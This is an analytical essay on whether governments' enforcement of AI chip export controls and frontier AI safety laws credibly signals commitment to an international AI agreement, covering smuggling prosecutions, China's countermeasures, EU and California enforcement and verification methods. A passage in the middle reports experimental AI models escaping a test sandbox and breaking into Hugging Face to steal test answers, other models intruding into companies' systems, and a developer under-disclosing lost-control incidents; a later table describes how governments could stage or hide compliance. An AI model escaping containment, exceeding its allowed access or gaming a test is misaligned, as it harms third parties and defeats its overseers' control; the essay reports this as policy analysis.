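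A standing budget is a clear example of an installment cost, and the BIS budget shows why Quek thought observers might discount such costs. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had given BIS, about a tenth of its budget. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* quotes senators who said this signaled to adversaries that it was "open season on U.S. technology". A year later the same administration wanted to nearly double the budget, so an official in Beijing would have been wrong to draw a firm conclusion from either number.

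Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Congress a different argument for the money in April 2026, saying that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He may be right, since the penalties of 2025 were larger than BIS's budget for the following fiscal year. That is a good reason to hire agents, but it makes the hiring a weaker signal of commitment to AI agreements, because a government with no interest in any agreement would hire them too.

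### Allies and transit countries

| Government | What it did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, July 2023 | Months of American pressure and a three-way understanding in January 2023 |
| Netherlands | Required licenses for more of ASML's chipmaking machines, September 2023 | The same |
| Singapore | Charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, February 2025 | An anonymous tip, and American questions about DeepSeek's chips |
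| Taiwan | Required licenses for exports to Huawei and SMIC, June 2025, and charged nine people over AI servers, August 2026 | The discovery of Taiwanese-made parts in a Huawei AI chip, then the American charges in the Super Micro case |
| Malaysia | Required permits to re-export American AI chips, July 2025 | Reports that Washington planned to restrict chip sales to Malaysia |

Japan and the Netherlands are the closest match to the hopeful version of the theory, in which a government restrains its own companies and others follow. The October 2022 rule had already cost American toolmakers Chinese customers, so Washington was asking both governments to accept losses like those it had imposed on its own companies. But the United States also claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology, so both governments knew it could restrict some of their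 companies' exports without their cooperation. Both were also US allies with their own concerns about China. The annual report acknowledges that allied controls on chipmaking equipment still don't match the American ones, which suggests that neither the example nor the pressure was enough to close the gap.

The order of events in Taiwan resembles that in the bribery cases. Five months after the American indictment, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager whom they called the "central figure". This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the 130 servers in the case allegedly reached China. The American case may have prompted this one or supplied evidence for it. But many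 of Nvidia's servers come from Taiwan, so prosecutors in both places would probably have found smuggling there anyway. Acorn and Allen made the same objection to the early bribery study.

Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed, more than a year before an American indictment named the company. In the earlier case, prosecutors accused the three men of lying to the companies that supplied the servers. Singapore's government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's export controls, but that it doesn't want companies to use Singapore to evade them. It was defending its reputation as a place to do business, which is reason enough to act even for a government that thinks the American controls are a mistake.

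Malaysia's permit rule is the clearest response to a threat, but the outcome was discouraging. In October 2025 Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States. According to BIS, such agreements require partners to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. Thirteen months later, the United States still put Malaysia on its list of five countries that need licenses.

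A government deciding whether to tighten its own law will notice that Malaysia did so and still got the restriction it had been trying to avoid. The US government can reply that smugglers kept using Malaysian ports and that a permit rule does little if nobody enforces it. Miller's condition for successful sanctions was that the target can escape punishment by complying. Under the November rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and further chip licensing, but the rule doesn't specify how much enforcement would get a country off the list.

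### How China responded

China has answered mostly with controls of its own. In 2023 it began to require licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron. On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted exports to 140 more companies, most of them Chinese. The next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, and within a week it opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

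The largest exchange came in the autumn of 2025. On September 29, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already restricted, which added thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that factories worldwide depend on. The requirement resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. Trump and Xi met on October 30, and each side suspended its new rule for a year.

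These reactions came within days of new American rules, and none came as soon after an arrest. This makes sense because a rule threatens every Chinese buyer, while a prosecution removes only one supplier. If Beijing draws conclusions about American resolve, it probably bases them on the rules and gives the prosecutions little weight.

China also tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In 2024 it created a state investment fund of about $47 billion for the chip industry, and in 2025 it told data centers with state funding to use Chinese chips. In 2026 it limited imports of the H200 even though its companies were short of computing power. According to James, Chinese chips had taken over the home market by August. Some of this would have happened without the controls, since Beijing had long wanted its own chip industry. The controls made the policy more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers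 customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

This record contains no sign of reciprocal restraint. China has not limited its own AI developers in response to an American prosecution, which is unsurprising because no American prosecution has limited an American developer.

### What Beijing can learn from a smuggling case

An American government that sincerely wants both countries to limit dangerous AI would arrest chip smugglers, and so would one that only wants to win. If 90% of each kind would do so, an observer who thought there was a 30% chance of facing a committed government should still think so after the arrest. The estimate may even fall, because a government that wanted a deal might go easy on some cases while it negotiated. If 60% of committed governments and 80% of the others would prosecute, the estimate drops to 24%.

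American officials have done little to suggest another interpretation. When prosecutors charged Lui, the head of the Justice Department's national security division promised to "protect the American advantage" in chips. The November rule says it will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, and it spares American companies in the same five countries. Kessler's testimony had "the AI Arms Race" in its title. Chinese officials have called the controls containment since 2022. Based on the controls' published aims, that is a fair description of their purpose, so better messaging would not change that view.

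The arrests are also only modest evidence of resolve, because prosecuting a smuggler costs the government very little. Giving up sales costs more, including the losses to American suppliers that followed each expansion of the list, and Washington has been willing to allow sales again.

### Practice for policing an agreement

On a more favorable view, enforcing chip controls builds abilities that an international AI agreement would need. Any serious limit on AI training would require governments to find out who has large numbers of chips and what they are using them for. MIRI's draft treaty depends on this, as do most competing proposals. The United States is now learning to trace servers through several countries, work with foreign police and convict people who lie about the buyer. The new rule requires data centers to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power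 each customer gets, and a registry for an international agreement would need the same information. This gives rival countries some reason to be less doubtful that the United States could enforce a cap, which is a separate question from whether it wants to.

I would give this argument real weight as a point about capability, but the cases also show how much gets through. In the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases, the servers at issue had allegedly reached China before anyone was charged. BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in fiscal 2025, covering 73 countries and every kind of controlled product. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Nobody can say what share of smuggling the prosecutions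 represent, because undetected shipments can't be counted.

The export control system also tracks only chips that leave for China or for places where Chinese companies might use them. A cap on training would require someone to inspect American data centers run by American developers. The skills used in export enforcement would transfer to that work, but export enforcement gives Beijing no evidence of whether Washington would allow such inspections or act on the findings.

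### Controls as bargaining chips

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The H200 arrangement replaced this revenue share with the 25% tariff. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter, it would have raised about $600 million, nearly twice what BIS collected in penalties in all of 2025.

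This is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, since a chip does the same work whether or not the seller has paid. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. His bureau's annual report criticizes the previous administration for "rubber-stamping" licenses and lists the restriction of the H20 among its achievements, although Washington agreed to license that chip a few months after restricting it. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the United States will relax its chip controls for money, and that the amount it requires changes.

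Trading away a control can be worthwhile, because lifting one can show the other side that it will benefit from complying. Had Washington relaxed the H200 rule in return for a Chinese limit on training, it would have shown somewhat less resolve but given China considerable assurance that compliance would be rewarded. Instead, it received money and relief from China's restrictions on minerals.

What China offers next time depends on which concessions can win relief from the chip controls. Suppose China loses 10 a year from the controls and would lose 6 from a cap on AI training. It would gain 4 by accepting the cap in exchange for an end to the controls. But if it can get the same relief by easing its limits on mineral exports, at a loss of 2, it gains 8 and has no reason to offer the cap. Beijing learned from the 2025 truce that it can trade mineral exports for relief.

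Responsibility for the controls has also moved closer to the officials who negotiate with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent also proposed the AI incident channel to China. Having one department in charge of both could make it easier to offer chips in exchange for limits on AI. It could equally convince Beijing that the United States adopts every control as something to bargain with, and the November rule's release three days before a summit would support that reading.

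Meanwhile, the controls are becoming less useful to the United States in negotiations. China now turns away many of the H200s that Washington is willing to sell, so it has less to gain from an offer to relax the controls and less to fear from a threat to tighten them. That may still change, because Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get and the November rule cuts off some of what they were renting abroad. But if the United States ever offers chips in exchange for a limit on AI, it will probably get worse terms than it would have in 2023.

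## Enforcement against AI developers

The United States has punished smugglers, a design software company and an equipment maker in chip cases, but none of these cases has limited what an American developer may train or release. A better test of restraint is whether a government will enforce a safety rule against its own leading AI companies when doing so visibly harms its own interests. The public record up to early December 2026 contains no case of a government fining one of its own frontier developers for breaking an AI safety law, or ordering one to stop a training run. The closest examples are a pending lawsuit in California and China's practice of keeping chatbots off the market until officials approve them.

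One episode prompted most of the recent Western cases. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The Next Web reported that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. Regulators in the European Union, California and Washington faced similar facts at the same time, so their responses are unusually easy to compare.

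### European powers over American companies

On paper, the EU's AI Act is the strongest of the Western laws. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

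The EU's AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and refusing a request for information is itself an offense (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Officials can also question staff and order changes (JURIST, 2026, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*).

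The EU has delayed other parts of the act. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply on the same day in August 2026, but lawmakers moved most of them to December 2027 after companies complained that technical standards were late. An observer could take the delay as a sign that the EU gives way when businesses object, but the powers over general-purpose models, which matter more for an agreement on frontier AI, did start on time.

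The EU's AI Office has announced no fine and has not restricted any model under its new powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not tell Euractiv which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office had found insufficient.

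The European Commission may be unable to punish the July incidents under the EU AI Act, because the act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and attacks real systems. The Commission can argue that a test becomes a real-world test once it reaches another company's servers. A developer would answer that nobody intended this and that the model was never for sale.

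Both known targets are American, so the requests are evidence of European resolve but provide little evidence of restraint. Fortune (2026) described the EU's enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambitions, and reported that the EU had fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before the announcement. Foreign observers who suspect protectionism can cite both the strategy and the fines.

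European enforcement can still harm Europe, because European businesses depend on American models and the United States may retaliate. In December 2025, eleven days after the EU fined the social network X €120 million under a different law, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, including the French AI developer Mistral. The EU would show considerable resolve if it blocked a leading American model despite such threats.

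To show restraint, the EU would have to apply the same rules to Mistral, its best-known AI developer. Virkkunen has said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so Mistral may have received one. But the Commission has not published the list of recipients, so foreign governments can't tell whether the EU is being even-handed.

The EU does have a visible, ongoing expense in staffing its AI Office. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is a small team for overseeing large AI developers, and the EU would want much of the same expertise even if it had no interest in an international agreement.

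### California's case against OpenAI

California is the government most clearly acting against a frontier developer based in its own territory, since OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers.

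No fine under California's SB 53 has become public, but one alleged violation has. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including for loss of control. Such a violation is easy to detect because anyone can check whether a document was published. If the accusation is right and California does nothing, other governments will have some reason to doubt that the state means to enforce the law.

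California responded to the Hugging Face attack using laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

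He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

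Any penalty would depend almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000 for both defendants combined. But California courts can also count each misleading communication to the public. In a case about pelvic implants, they fined Johnson & Johnson $302 million by counting about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. A similar count at the full $2,500 would allow a penalty of around $600 million against each defendant.

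Bonta's request for a court order matters more than the money. He wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. An order that kept the company from testing its most capable models until it could contain them might delay its next release by months. California would share the company's financial loss, because the state taxes the company and its employees' high incomes.

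So far the lawsuit has cost the state only legal fees, which any ambitious attorney general might spend for the publicity. It will be much better evidence of commitment if Bonta or his successor refuses an easy settlement and accepts an order that slows the company down.

However, the federal government, not California, would sign an agreement with China, so a Chinese official has to estimate what Washington would do. Washington has been hostile to state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. If California wins its case over federal objections, the official learns that American courts and states can restrain developers, but may conclude that the president is less committed than they had thought.

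### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it mainly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Neither state can have an enforcement record yet.

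The audits may prove more useful to foreign observers than the fines. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and observers abroad cannot tell whether the developers follow them. An auditor who finds a breach gives these observers a second source of information, and the state must then either punish the violation or visibly ignore it.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency's motives are hard to judge from outside. Its investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models but doesn't sell them (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). News of the investigation came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory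 accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The government may have been backing the accord with the threat of enforcement, or the administration may not have settled on a policy.

Three stronger proposals are before Congress, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

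| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for some harms, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would constrain the government the most. Officials enforcing a law that punishes violations afterward can spare a favored company by not opening a case, but if a rule requires approval first, someone has to sign that approval, and a foreign government can ask why. The SAFE AI Act would give the government more detailed knowledge of what its companies are doing, which it would need before vouching for them to anyone else. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and frontier AI can change a lot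 in that time.

### How large are the fines?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or about $7.7 million an hour. A $1 million fine is roughly 0.006% of that quarter's revenue. The table shows how long the company took to bring in revenue equal to each maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
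|---|---|---|
| California, per violation, or New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, 3% of $68 billion | $2 billion | 11 days |

The two EU rows differ because the AI Act bases fines on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (an annual rate of $5.6 billion) and $17 billion in the same quarter a year later (an annual rate of $68 billion). For a company growing this fast, a fine based on the previous year's turnover could be less than a tenth of one based on the current year's.

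State fines of this size can't deter much by themselves. Suppose finishing a required risk assessment would delay a model by a week and cost the developer 1% of that week's revenue, which for Anthropic is about $13 million. Even if the company were certain to pay a $1 million fine, skipping the assessment would save it $12 million. Bad publicity, the risk of lawsuits, and repeated violations may change the calculation.

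The largest fines are harder to bear than a comparison with revenue suggests. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which a $2 billion fine would have more than quadrupled.

Even a $2 billion fine is a weaker signal of commitment than it looks, because the government keeps the money and its own losses are indirect. A $1 million fine costs the government almost nothing, so even a government with no interest in any agreement could impose such fines frequently.

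By contrast, few governments would order a company to delay a release only to look responsible. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, and would reach $25 billion in the fourth if it grew at that rate again. If withholding a new model for three months removed a tenth of the fourth-quarter growth, the company would lose about $800 million in revenue. The government would lose the tax on it, the goodwill of an important industry and perhaps some of its lead over foreign developers.

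A government could give up even more by stopping a training run than by delaying a release, especially if rivals kept training. That may be too much to expect of even a committed government acting alone. A delayed release is therefore a more realistic test of commitment, provided that the government chooses a model that customers want.

### Costly acts for other reasons

The US government has already shown that it will penalize a leading AI developer, though it did so because the company refused to remove safety restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain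 risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended most of the measures in March.

This act also hurt the government, since the military lost access to models it was using for classified work. It shows that Washington can override the interests of a national champion. But a government that wanted few limits on military AI had more reason to do it than one that wanted many. Suppose that 5% of the governments that are committed to an AI agreement would punish a company for such restrictions, and that 20% of uncommitted governments would. A rival that had put the chance of commitment at 30% should lower it to about 10% after seeing the punishment.

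The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, came closer to restraining developers in late 2026. The New York Times reported in early December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, after private breakthroughs raised fears about the encryption that protects the internet.

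The request had no legal force. The two companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced new safeguards and restricted access to the findings, but no pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's effort to a secret regulatory regime. The agency disputed the reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

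A leak can be more convincing evidence of a government's restraint than an announcement, because a government that hides its restraint isn't trying to impress foreigners with it. But the motive is unclear in this case. The US government would have made the same request whether it feared for everyone's encryption or wanted to keep new code-breaking methods for itself, and the NSA would be the natural agency to make it in either case. The denial also removed whatever reassurance the leak had given, since a government that wants credit for slowing down dangerous research would not publicly deny doing so.

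### China and its own developers

China restricts the release of AI products more directly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Baidu introduced its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading abroad, but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after officials had approved it. China accepted a delay of more than five months to an important domestic product, although a shortage of computing power may have contributed to the delay.

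The tests focus on content. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer. They test the model on at least 300 of these, drawn at random, and it has to refuse at least 95%. Many of the prohibited subjects are political. Since September 2025, companies also have to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

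Enforcement has mostly affected smaller products. In the first phase of a campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs. The 2023 rules set no fines of their own and refer to other laws, though regulators can suspend a service.

The Chinese government imposed its largest penalties on technology companies before it issued rules on generative AI. It fined the online retailer Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market position, and the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion in 2022 for violating data laws. Alibaba's fine was 4% of its 2019 domestic revenue, a higher share than the AI Act allows for a general-purpose model. Investors lost far more than the fines as share prices fell across the industry. The government can clearly impose losses on China's leading companies.

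Foreign analysts doubt China's purposes in regulating AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote in 2023 that information control was a central goal of China's early AI rules, though he also thought other countries could learn from some of their provisions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites his later work as evidence that China has retreated from stricter safety proposals, in a debate where some argued that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The paper describes a similar retreat in the US Congress, where lobbyists argued that strict rules would hand the advantage to China, so fear of the other country apparently led each government to relax its plans.

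The rule that delayed Ernie protects the Communist Party's control over information, so even a Chinese government with no interest in an AI agreement had every reason to enforce it. The delay would be strong evidence of restraint if the rule had been about dangerous capabilities. American observers should conclude roughly what Chinese observers can conclude from the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which is that the other country's government will hurt a leading AI company for the sake of something it values, but has not yet shown that it values frontier safety in this way.

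The registration system is still useful because officials who can use it to hold back a chatbot for its answers about politics could also use it to hold back one that helps design weapons, if they had the right tests. The United States has no comparable power over releases and will not have it unless Congress passes one of the bills before it.

### What a foreign government could check

Much of this enforcement is easy to follow from abroad. Xinhua reported Bonta's lawsuit within a day and included the figures of 80 and 27 incidents. A contested lawsuit is also hard to fake, because the defendant's lawyers will dispute every claim and third parties have their own evidence. Hugging Face, for example, did its own investigation of the attack and published its findings. A quiet settlement between a regulator and a friendly company would be much less convincing.

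Some acts that look more impressive are harder to confirm.

| Act at home | What outsiders can check | How a government could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Payment in the company's accounts | Return the money through a contract or subsidy |
| Delayed release | Whether customers can use the model | Choose a model that wasn't ready, or keep using it in secret |
| Halted training run | Very little from outside the data center | Resume the run elsewhere or divide it among several sites |
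| Published safety test | The report | Test a different or weakened model |
| Chip inspection | The number of chips on site, if inspectors can enter | Keep undeclared chips somewhere else |

Counting chips is the most practical of these checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that international inspectors could start right away by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few companies can make advanced chips and their output is comparatively easy to monitor. Counting chips also requires a government to stop smuggling. A quantity like the roughly 10,000 chips that could have reached China in the Super Micro case would make a national count unreliable.

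A chip count does not show what the chips are being used for. Developers can spread one large training run across many sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that even data centers with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring for this reason. Inspectors can't rely on power consumption alone, because a government trying to deceive them could probably disguise training as other work. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared computations and compare the results, but this would require a data center that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets. Another option is to limit how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but couldn't be used efficiently in a larger training run.

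When a government holds back or approves a model based on a safety test, a rival needs to know that the examiners tested the same model that the company trains or sells. Scher and Thiergart expect simple technical methods for checking this to become available soon, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. The science of testing is also young, so even an authentic result may not prove that the model is safe.

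Baker and colleagues organize the possible checks into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that record data traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and espionage. A state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve several problems with them. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff.

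The chance that a whistleblower exposes a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose a government claims to have stopped a training run but secretly restarts it, and each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting this within a year. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 18%. If 200 people know, it is 87%. The real figure for a state project would be lower, since people who share the same loyalties and fears tend to stay silent together. Faking a halt at a large commercial laboratory would still be risky, and the risk would grow with the size of the run.

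Existing whistleblower channels do not reach the other governments in an agreement. California protects employees who report to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has its own whistleblower tool, but an American engineer who told Beijing that a halted training run had resumed might face prosecution for espionage. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss narrowly defined, confidential reporting and ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state. Two governments would have to agree in advance on what an employee may report, to whom, and which trade secrets the report must not reveal.

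Companies will resist some enforcement. xAI asked a court to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets. The court refused in March 2026, as JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* reports. A foreign inspection would reveal much more than a summary, and to a government that a developer has stronger reasons to distrust.

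As a first step, a government that has delayed a domestic model could let foreign inspectors count the chips in the data center where the model was trained and interview some of the staff about how the chips were used during the delay. This would expose few secrets, because the developer would not have to share its code or the model's weights. The visit would not rule out a second, hidden site, but to hide one, the government would have to keep that site's entire staff quiet as well.
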